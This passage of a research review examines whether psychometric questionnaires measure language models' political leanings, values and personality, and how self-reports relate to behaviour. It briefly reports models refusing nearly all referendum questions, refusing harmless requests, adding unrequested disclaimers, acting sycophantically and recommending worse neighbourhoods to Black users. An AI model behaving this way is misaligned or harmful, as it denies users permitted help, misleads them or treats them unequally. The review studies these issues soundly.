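|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | agree | disagree | left | left | left |
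| Right-wing | disagree | agree | right | right | right |
| Agrees with everything | agree | agree | left | right | centre |
| Disagrees with everything | disagree | disagree | right | left | centre |

Using both statements removes the false lean to one side, but it makes the last two respondents look like moderates. A researcher should therefore also report how often a model accepts or rejects both statements in a pair.

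In tests reported in *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. A person could consistently hold both views. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the difference in political leaning to how the statements frame the issue, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same two answers.

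### Forced and open answers to the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

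Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. To see what such prompts do, Röttger and colleagues first gave the test to ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, without telling them they had to choose.

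Even the model that gave the most valid answers did so for only 76% of the statements, and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers. In 95 of the 100 invalid answers the researchers read, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion. It gave arguments for both sides in 63 and refused outright in only six.

When the prompt included an instruction to choose, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80% of the time, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction, but not when the user claimed that they would otherwise lose their job. Whether a model had a political position at all therefore depended on the instruction.

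Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model would normally not take sides, we learn little about it from the side it takes when forced to choose. They are right about chatbots that are free to discuss both sides. A forced answer is more relevant if a company plans to use the model for yes/no decisions, but then the test should use the company's prompt.

The wording of the opening question also affected the results. Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model with ten versions of it, such as one asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart but moved about 3 points within it, more than the distance between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements depending on the wording, and Mistral did so on 14.

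Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post with a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. No statement changed in the opposite direction.

Röttger and colleagues describe this as a shift towards right-leaning libertarian answers. On the economic axis, about two-thirds of the changes moved each model to the right. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so its political direction depended only on which statements the model had agreed with before. A model that had agreed with mostly left-wing economic statements would move right just by agreeing less often. The result is good evidence that the format changes how readily a model agrees, but weaker evidence that its politics differ in free text.

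Ten wordings are also too few to find rare changes. If 1% of paraphrases reverse an answer, a sample of ten has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 500 has less than a 1% chance. *Yes, no, maybe?* (Haller, Vamvas and Jäger, 2024) used 500 paraphrases of every statement in the test. Even models that were stable overall reversed their answers to some paraphrases, and the same model could be much more stable on one statement than on another. Models also agreed more with statements that had a positive tone, so a more positive paraphrase can change the result even when its political content is the same.

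### Reversing the politics of a statement

Faulborn and colleagues designed a measure that accounts for several of these problems. They combined the 62 Political Compass statements with 27 from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey with documented methods. GPT-4 wrote two more versions of each statement, one with the same meaning and one expressing the opposite political view, and a researcher checked them all. They asked each of the three versions in ten ways, making 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, giving 88,110 responses.

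Nine of the ten ways of asking allowed free text. A second model classified each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For statements on one political side $d$, with $A$ agreeing, $D$ disagreeing and $N$ neutral responses, the bias is

$$B_d = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}$$

and the overall political score is

$$\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). It is a half-difference, like the trait estimate from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so a model that agrees with every item and one that always answers neutrally both score zero.

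Two of the findings on political leaning held up under this test. No model was clearly right-wing, and instruction-tuned models were to the left of their base versions in all three families that included both. The leftward shift also appeared across the different ways of asking. Since the score cancels a general tendency to agree, that tendency can't explain the shift.

The size of the lean was less certain. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and even the most left-leaning models were far from the extreme. GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey statements. The rank correlation between the two sets of statements (Kendall's tau) was 0.60 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones. Ignoring ties, this means that about 80% of pairs of models were in the same order on both sets for cultural issues, and about 86% for economic ones. A claim that one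 model is further left than another may therefore depend on the questionnaire.

Base models had no reliable political position. The smallest Llama 2 base model was moderately left-wing when asked for its "opinion" and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". Requiring a rating from 1 to 5 shifted scores far more than rewording an open question did.

The reversed statements may not match the originals in tone. One original statement favours a strong leader who "does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Its reversal sounds much more positive, calling it crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and is accountable to the people. If models prefer positive statements, as *Yes, no, maybe?* found, such a pair would exaggerate a democratic lean. Comparing the tone of the left-wing and right-wing versions would show whether this affects the average.

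### Do newer models answer more consistently?

Larger models are steadier but still sensitive to wording. *The Generation Gap* (2024), an earlier study, tested eight versions of the prompt on 249 questions from the World Values Survey. The versions produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of the questions, although at least six of the eight agreed on 68.1%.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) applied ten changes to questions from the same survey and tested nine models in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine favoured the last answer option, to varying degrees. Larger models were generally more robust, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrases and to combinations of changes. Kang cites a larger set of results from the same project, with 18 models and 334,800 interviews, in which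 almost all the models favoured the last option.

On a political scale, a model's preference for the last answer shifts its score left or right, depending on which answer is listed last. Averaging over both orders removes this shift but not the effect of paraphrasing.

#### Adding someone else's answers

Another approach is to make the answers more stable by giving the model examples. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, showed models how a Swiss member of parliament had answered 60 political questions and had them predict that politician's answer to another. They repeated this for 192 members. They measured a model's bias as its average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who had said yes.

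Across 50 paraphrases, the standard deviation of the largest Llama 3.1 model's bias was 30 percentage points without the examples, 12 with them, and 20 when random answers replaced the real ones. In the smallest Llama model, random answers worked about as well as real ones, so showing the answer format accounted for much of its improvement.

A model could also be stable because it ignores the questions. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo, a small open model, was among the most stable, but it predicted "no" in 1,156 of 1,222 cases. The method measures how well a model predicts politicians' answers, not the model's own position. The largest Llama model predicted them well, with an average bias only 5 points in size, but that doesn't show it would be neutral without them.

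#### Questionnaire answers and referendum votes

Recent models still lean left on political questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered to the left of the average member. Neither their country of origin nor whether their weights were public predicted their position.

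According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work by David Rozado found that models leaned the same way politically across many questionnaires. Barmettler tested whether this lean also appears in decisions by having nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in the main version, which left eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

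These models agreed slightly more with the left-wing Social Democrats than with the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, by 4 percentage points, but agreed more with Die Mitte on the referendums, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes, though with eight models only a very strong relationship would have been detectable.

Barmettler concludes that the left-wing lean may not extend beyond abstract questions. But the two tests differed in other ways. The questionnaire had four answer options and included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum test had two options and only a short summary.

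The models may also have learned the results in training. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 close ones, which would be surprising if it relied only on a summary. If centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that reproduced the results would look centrist. Referendums held after the models' training would be a better test.

Two models, Grok and Mistral, voted no on most proposals, whether "yes" was the progressive or the conservative answer. Grok voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral on 78% and 88%. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change, but a preference for the word "no" would produce the same votes. Asking the models whether to keep the current law would distinguish the two explanations.

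Some models also answered differently depending on the language of the question. Across German, French, Italian and Romansh, consistency ranged from 50% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-5.4. *PReSS* (2025) tested 12 models on 19 political topics and found that how firmly they kept their positions under counterarguments varied by model and topic. An overall score can hide both kinds of variation.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

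Moral judgements can be just as sensitive to format. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives over fewer and humans over animals. Many of these preferences reversed when the choices were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Jung, Lutz and colleagues ran a broader check in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 models a sexism inventory, a scale of racist beliefs about Black Americans and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, presenting each item in a fresh context. They measured how many answers stayed the same after a change.

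When items were rephrased, most models fell within the range of 144 Americans who had answered both versions. This standard was lenient because it excluded only values that would be outliers among individual people. Gemma 3 12B met this standard on the morality test despite keeping only 41% of its answers. Replacing a colon with a question mark changed fewer answers, and most models kept at least 75% of theirs.

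Reversing the order of the options had a larger effect. The table shows the share of unchanged answers for five of the models.

| Model | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Each number kept its meaning when the options were reordered. Gemma 3 1B changed every answer on the racism scale, so it may have chosen options by their position. If so, its score reflects the order of the options, not the model's attitudes. The larger models were more consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed more than a third of its answers about morality.

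#### Sensible correlations, poor predictions

The correlations between tests resembled those found in people, but none of the three below was significant at the 5% level. With 17 models, that requires a correlation of about 0.48 in size. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (0.47), and models that valued authority more tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Models that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). A tendency to agree could help explain the positive correlations but not the negative one.

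Jung and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' behaviour in ordinary tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. If the tests worked, models that scored higher on an attitude should have shown more of it in the tasks. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative.

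The housing result is more worrying. Jung and colleagues used an index of income, employment and other neighbourhood conditions to compare recommendations for users whose descriptions differed only in race. Larger models within a family tended to recommend worse neighbourhoods to Black users relative to white ones, yet scored lower on the racism scale. A safety team that chose models by their questionnaire scores would therefore have tended to pick those with more biased housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that openly offensive statements trigger safeguards that a request for housing advice does not.

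The sexism result is less clear because of how the researchers scored the letters. They counted stereotyped words, and their list of "communal" words, meant to mark stereotypes of women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman will therefore contain more listed words than the same letter about a man, just because of the pronouns. This affects only one of five word categories, but the comparison needs to be repeated without pronouns.

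### The circle of values

Value questionnaires need a different structural check. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values, such as power and achievement, next to each other and conflicting values, such as power and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), on opposite sides. If a questionnaire works, the correlation between two values should fall as the distance between them around the circle grows.

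A tendency to give high ratings can hide this pattern. Place value $j$ at angle $\varphi_j$ and give respondent $p$ a position $(u_p, v_p)$ and a general lean $b_p$:

$$x_{pj} = u_p\cos\varphi_j + v_p\sin\varphi_j + b_p$$

If $u$ and $v$ each have variance $\sigma^2$ and all three terms are unrelated, the covariance between two values is

$$\operatorname{cov}(x_i, x_j) = \sigma^2\cos(\varphi_i - \varphi_j) + \sigma_b^2$$

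With ten evenly spaced values and no lean, neighbouring values correlate at 0.81 and opposite values at −1. If the lean has three times the variance of $u$, the correlations rise to 0.95 and 0.50. All the values then appear positively related, even opposites such as power and universalism.

Subtracting each respondent's average across the ten values removes their overall lean toward high or low ratings and restores the circular pattern in Schwartz's theory. But the subtraction also produces negative correlations by itself, because ten unrelated scores with equal variances would correlate at −0.11 afterward. So negative correlations alone don't show that a model's answers follow the theory, which also requires the values to appear in the right order around the circle.

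Jung and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Ye and colleagues found that a value questionnaire had low validity. That result alone doesn't show whether the circle is missing or hidden by a lean.

Scoring values from free text might reveal the circle more clearly, because a rating scale doesn't affect the answers. Ratings may also mismeasure particular values, such as hedonism, which models expressed only when asked indirectly. But that finding concerns the level of one value, not the correlations among ten, so it doesn't establish that free text reproduces the circle better. A fair comparison would score the same models both ways, subtract the averages each time and compare the order of the values. It would also need more than one scoring model, since a scorer that links power with achievement because their meanings are similar could create part of the circle itself.

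### Which claims hold across formats

The best-supported claim about attitudes is that instruction-tuned models tend to lean left on general political statements. It holds for forced-choice and open-ended answers, for reworded or reversed statements, and for models from 2023 to 2026. It doesn't yet extend to decisions, because the referendum results don't show the same pattern and have several possible explanations.

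More precise claims usually depend on one format. A model's coordinates on the Political Compass change with the opening question, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on the questionnaire. Some models, such as the Gemini version that refused nearly every referendum question, may have no usable score in a given format. For these models, the refusal rate is a better description of what users will encounter than an imputed position in the centre.

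Low scores on sexism or racism scales are the least safe to generalise from. They may accurately show that a model rejects prejudiced statements, but the housing results give no reason to expect it to treat people equally.

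## Comparing scores with behaviour and with measures built for models

A model that always gave the same flattering description of itself would pass every check on wording, format and order, but a company considering it for customer service still wouldn't know how the model treats customers. To find out, the company would have to compare the model's scores with what it does, as Jung and colleagues did when they asked models for housing recommendations.

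### What a fair comparison needs

A behavioural task can test a questionnaire score only if both involve the same trait. If an extraversion score fails to predict how a model gambles, the score may still be accurate, since sociable people needn't be gamblers.

Researchers also need several tasks, because behaviour in any one task depends on details unrelated to the trait. Random variation limits how strongly two measures can correlate. If their reliabilities are $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the highest correlation to expect is $\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$. For a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 and a single task with a reliability of 0.2, this limit is 0.42. The average of ten such tasks has a reliability of about 0.71, which raises the limit to 0.80.

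The questionnaire and the tasks shouldn't share a response format, or a method effect could make their scores correlate. For example, a model that leans towards high numbers might give itself a 5 for taking risks and then stake 90 of its 100 points on a gamble.

### Questionnaires and replies to everyday questions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* nearly meets these conditions. The researchers gave eight open-weight models two questionnaires about Schwartz's ten values and two about the Big Five. They then measured how likely the same models were to produce replies that express those values and traits.

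The replies came from a dataset called Value Portrait, which has five possible replies to each of 104 real questions and dilemmas. For this dataset, 681 people had completed short questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing a value or trait if people with higher scores on it identify more with the reply (a correlation of at least 0.30). For a value or trait $c$, let $\ell_q$ be the average of $\log P$ over the replies to question $q$ that express $c$, where $P$ is the model's probability of producing the whole reply. The model's score is the average of $\ell_q$ over the $n$ questions that have at least one such reply:

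$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}$$

The researchers ranked each model's values and traits by this score and compared the ranking with the one from each questionnaire.

| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and short value questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Replies and long value questionnaire | 0.31 |
| Replies and short value questionnaire | 0.28 |
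| Long and short Big Five questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Replies and long Big Five questionnaire | 0.26 |
| Replies and short Big Five questionnaire | 0.11 |

The short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones, so they agree partly because they share wording. Agreement between the questionnaires and the replies is low, but the two are still related. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, even among people whose data the researchers had set aside for this check.

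Some of the disagreement could come from scoring replies by their probability. Each extra token makes a reply less likely, whatever it expresses. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each lower $\log P$ by about 14. The gap remained when the researchers averaged over tokens, but conventional phrasing would still make some replies more likely. A value could therefore rank high in every model just because its replies use ordinary wording.

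A test with persona prompts avoids this problem because it compares the same replies with and without the persona. The researchers told seven of the models to answer as, for example, a woman, an elderly person or someone with right-wing views. They then used cosine similarity to compare the resulting changes in the ten values with differences between groups in the European Social Survey. A cosine of 1 means the model's values changed in the same pattern as the human ones. The average cosine was 0.60 on the long value questionnaire and 0.47 on the short one, but −0.03 for the replies.

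Opposite personas gave opposite results for the replies, with 0.62 for women and −0.59 for men, and 0.65 for left-wing views and −0.69 for right-wing views. One would expect this if every persona changed the replies in much the same way, since men and women differ from the average person in opposite directions. The models apparently had information about how such people fill in a questionnaire, but it had little effect on which replies they favoured.

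### Decisions in matched tasks

In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) developed decision tasks that each target one facet of the BFI-2. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the number and explanation together from 1 to 5. On a sample of 200 responses, its scores closely matched those of human raters.

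The researchers tested the tasks on Chinese participants and revised them over three rounds, keeping 11 that correlated significantly with people's questionnaire scores. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. Perfect agreement would therefore be the wrong standard for models. Even these figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers replaced tasks that didn't correlate.

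For each of 14 models, Yang and colleagues calculated a gap between self-reports $K$ and decisions $D$ by averaging the squared differences over the five traits and three runs:

$$G = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

Eleven models had a larger gap than people did. The table shows the gap for five of the models, along with their scores on two traits.

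| Respondent | Conscientiousness, self-report | Conscientiousness, decisions | Neuroticism, self-report | Neuroticism, decisions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.19 | 3.01 | 2.82 | 2.89 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.00 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | 3.06 | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.92 | 2.61 | 2.22 | 2.93 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5 | 4.97 | 3.76 | 1.08 | 3.39 | 1.789 |
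| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.75 | 3.54 | 1.89 | 3.56 | 1.834 |

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model's self-reports are accurate. Qwen3 1.7B has the smallest gap because nearly all its scores are close to the midpoint. The method also makes a large gap likely for any model with extreme self-reports. Yang and colleagues adjusted the decision scores to match the human distribution, which keeps them away from the ends of the scale, but didn't adjust the self-reports in this way.

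For a company comparing models, it matters more whether models that report more of a trait also show more of it in their decisions. Yang and colleagues' published averages allow a rough check. Across the 14 models, self-reports and decisions correlate at 0.45 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for openness, −0.10 for agreeableness, −0.17 for extraversion and −0.42 for neuroticism. The corresponding correlations in people were between 0.38 and 0.56. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be significant, and none of the models' correlations does. But they average close to zero, so they give no sign of a general link.

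The tasks still ask for a number, as the questionnaire does. If higher numbers usually meant more of the trait in both, a tendency to choose high numbers would have made self-reports and decisions agree more, so it can't easily explain why they agree so little.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask what the respondent would do. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports often failed to predict which models showed more of a trait in these situations. The researchers note that a mismatch does not always mean the self-report was false, because a model can act against its general preference when nearly everyone agrees on what to do in a situation.

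*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared Big Five scores with behaviour in five tasks, including tests of stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In each task, the associations between scores and behaviour typically agreed with those expected from human research 45% to 57% of the time, about what chance would give if only the direction of an association counted. Qwen models were a partial exception, because all their trait scores related to one measure of honesty as expected. This comparison is a less direct test than the other two, because a broad trait such as extraversion may have little to do with stereotyping even in people.

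### When self-reports do predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports the clearest positive result. The researchers gave models a Big Five questionnaire and questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts a specific action from a person's intention to do it and their beliefs about it. When a model answered the planned-behaviour questions and did the task in the same session, its answers predicted its behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, and far better than Big Five scores did.

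Part of this success depended on asking the questions and giving the task in the same session. A model that has just written that it would correct a user's mistake can read that answer when the user makes one. When the questions and the task were in separate sessions, the link between self-report and behaviour collapsed for sycophancy, but other links survived. Those are better evidence that a self-report reflects something lasting in the model, because the model could not copy its earlier answers.

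Yang and colleagues also narrowed the gap by prompting the model, before each decision, to state its personality, identify which traits the situation involved and plan an action that fitted them. This reduced the gap in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding the model of its persona produced most of the improvement (0.33, against 0.42 for the full procedure).

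These results are useful for making a model play a character consistently, but less useful for predicting how it behaves by default, because the procedure changes the behaviour to fit the description. The experiment also used a single run per model, and some gaps without the procedure were very different from those in the main test. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's gap was 1.86 in this experiment and 0.75 in the main test.

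### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

A human questionnaire might fail to predict a model's behaviour only because its items cover the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tested this explanation with 300 new items about chatbot behaviour, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh context.

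Contreras used factor analysis to select 100 of the rated statements and group them into five scales. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user, deference covers staying within instructions and withholding judgement, and guardedness covers caution and refusals. Boldness combines originality with confident opinions, and verbosity covers unrequested caveats, background and offers of help. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97 for every scale, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with those from the last 15.

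To see how the models behaved, Contreras gave them 20 everyday messages, including one from someone planning to boil an expensive steak. Each model replied to each message five times, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the five characteristics, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
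|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges mostly agreed on how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports hardly matched either group's ratings. For guardedness, unreliable human ratings can't explain the mismatch. They were reliable enough to allow a correlation with self-reports of up to 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded.

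Verbosity was the best case, at 0.40 out of a possible 0.56. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with word count, so models that called themselves verbose didn't write noticeably longer replies.

The responsiveness result is a reason for caution about using language models as judges. A researcher using only the AI judges would have found a correlation of 0.53 and might have concluded that the scale worked. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several scales. The difference could still come from a shared idea, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

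#### Could a tendency to agree produce the five scales?

About half the statements in the original pool were reverse-keyed, which should have controlled for acquiescence. But Contreras had assigned the keys for 12 planned topics, and the factor analysis regrouped the statements into five scales, which removed the balance. Under the published scoring rules, all the statements on each scale count in the same direction, so agreement always raises scores for guardedness, boldness and verbosity and lowers scores for responsiveness and deference.

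On some scales, agreeing with either of two opposite statements moves the score in the same direction. Agreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" lowers the responsiveness score, and so does agreeing with "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". Gemma 3 27B had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49, so its average answer to these statements was 4.51. Agreeing with "I state things plainly without qualifying language" raises the boldness score, and so does agreeing with a statement about adding reminders that individual situations differ.

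The deference scores have a similar problem. They range from 1.01 to 1.98, and Contreras concludes that every model rejects a deferential description of itself. These scores correspond to raw averages of 4.02 to 4.99, and every model agreed with nearly all of the 26 statements. Many of the statements are flattering, such as one about re-examining the evidence when a user disagrees.

A general tendency to agree would also make some scales correlate. Disagreement raises both responsiveness and deference, so these two should correlate positively with each other and negatively with the other three scales. The three largest correlations fit this pattern: 0.43 between responsiveness and deference, −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and −0.64 between deference and guardedness. The other seven were at most 0.28 in size, so a single tendency to agree can't account for all five scales.

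The same models' BFI answers are further evidence of acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements. Alpha for extraversion was 0.93 for the forward-keyed items alone and 0.17 for the full scale, as expected if acquiescence rather than extraversion drove much of the variation. Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate consistency. Applying the forward-reverse test to the original 240 statements would show by how much, but the test can't be used on the final scales because they have no statements keyed in the opposite direction.

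This weakens the main conclusion. Contreras argues that human vocabulary can't be the reason self-reports fail to predict behaviour, because they fail even when the questions suit language models, but the response format could still be the reason. Contreras's scenario items covered the same topics as the rated statements without asking for agreement, and the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Until someone tests a balanced version, it's unclear whether models describe themselves wrongly or whether ratings are a poor way to get their descriptions.

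#### What 25 models can support

The high alphas come entirely from differences between the 25 models. Within a single model, alpha across its 30 runs was mostly close to zero, as expected in fresh contexts.

Twenty-five models can differ from one another in at most 24 independent ways. A standard method for choosing the number of factors gave 19, but Contreras settled on five because they were easier to interpret and replicated better. Choosing 100 of 240 statements because they correlated in these models also raises alpha. Measuring how much would require new models, since the same models answer almost identically when run again.

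The average correlation with human ratings had a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so even a moderate average link with behaviour is unlikely for these scales. The data are less informative about any one scale. The interval for verbosity, for example, ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

### Stable differences that aren't yet traits

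Models can differ consistently even if questionnaires describe the differences badly. Kriegmair and Wulff analysed roughly 75 million word ratings and found that deviations specific to one model and one word made up 16.9% of the variance on average. This share is separate from the consensus on each word, each model's general lean and noise. In simulated data without such deviations, their estimated share stayed below 0.033%, so chance does not plausibly explain the 16.9%. A model's deviations on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other scales as from other models' deviations.

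This design avoids the main weakness of the five-scale questionnaire by putting a constant lean towards high or low numbers into a separate term, but it doesn't remove every response habit. Suppose model $j$ exaggerates by multiplying each word's distance from the average by $s_j$. Its rating then differs from the consensus by $(s_j - 1)\tau_i$. This difference varies from word to word, so it counts as a model-specific deviation. A tendency to use the ends of the scale could therefore account for some of the 16.9%.

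Even without that complication, these deviations needn't be traits. If one model takes "bat" to mean the animal and another takes it to mean sports equipment, they will differ consistently on how exciting the word is, how it sounds and how it feels to touch. That is a stable difference in how they read a word, with no obvious consequence for how they treat users. For the deviations to reflect a trait, many of them would have to depend on one quantity per model:

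$$\iota_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\theta_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is model $j$'s level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the trait affects the rating of word $i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is what remains. A researcher would then have to show that $\theta_j$ predicts behaviour, a question Kriegmair and Wulff leave open. For example, a model that rates many words for minor wrongdoing as unusually immoral should also give harsher advice about minor wrongdoing.

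### Replacing human tests or repairing them

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and build new ones. One reason they give is that many studies make predictions that could hardly fail. A researcher can call a model's personality human-like if its average scores resemble people's, and call it different if they don't. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to identify dimensions on which models really differ, write items to measure them, calibrate those items on a defined population of models and test predictions that would be surprising if the theory were wrong.

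Contreras's results give good reason to doubt that new items are enough. The items concern things chatbots actually do, yet the scales still have a likely agreement bias, too few respondents and almost no link with behaviour. Sühr and colleagues themselves list problems that any new test would face, including the lack of an agreed population of models and the speed at which models change. They also accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully without measuring a trait. A human questionnaire could be useful in the same way if its scores ranked models by their behaviour.

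Researchers who would rather repair human tests can use existing methods, which include balancing positively and negatively keyed items, averaging over orders and formats, and asking about specific actions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* recommends adding a measure based on the probabilities of realistic replies. A human questionnaire is the obvious choice for simulating survey respondents, because the aim is to reproduce human answers.

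Removing a known bias doesn't connect a score to behaviour. A balanced questionnaire with stable results may measure only a self-description that the model learned in training. Rewriting the items for models hasn't solved the problem so far. Adapted items were about as unstable as the originals in PERSIST, and four of the five traits still merged in the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested.

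Both approaches usually start with self-reports and check behaviour afterwards. Researchers could instead start with human ratings of replies from many models and look for dimensions on which the models differ. They could then test items from human questionnaires alongside new ones and keep those that predict the ratings, using some models to choose the items and others to test them. They would keep an item about parties if it predicted how a model talks to customers, and drop an item about disclaimers if it didn't predict how many disclaimers the model writes.
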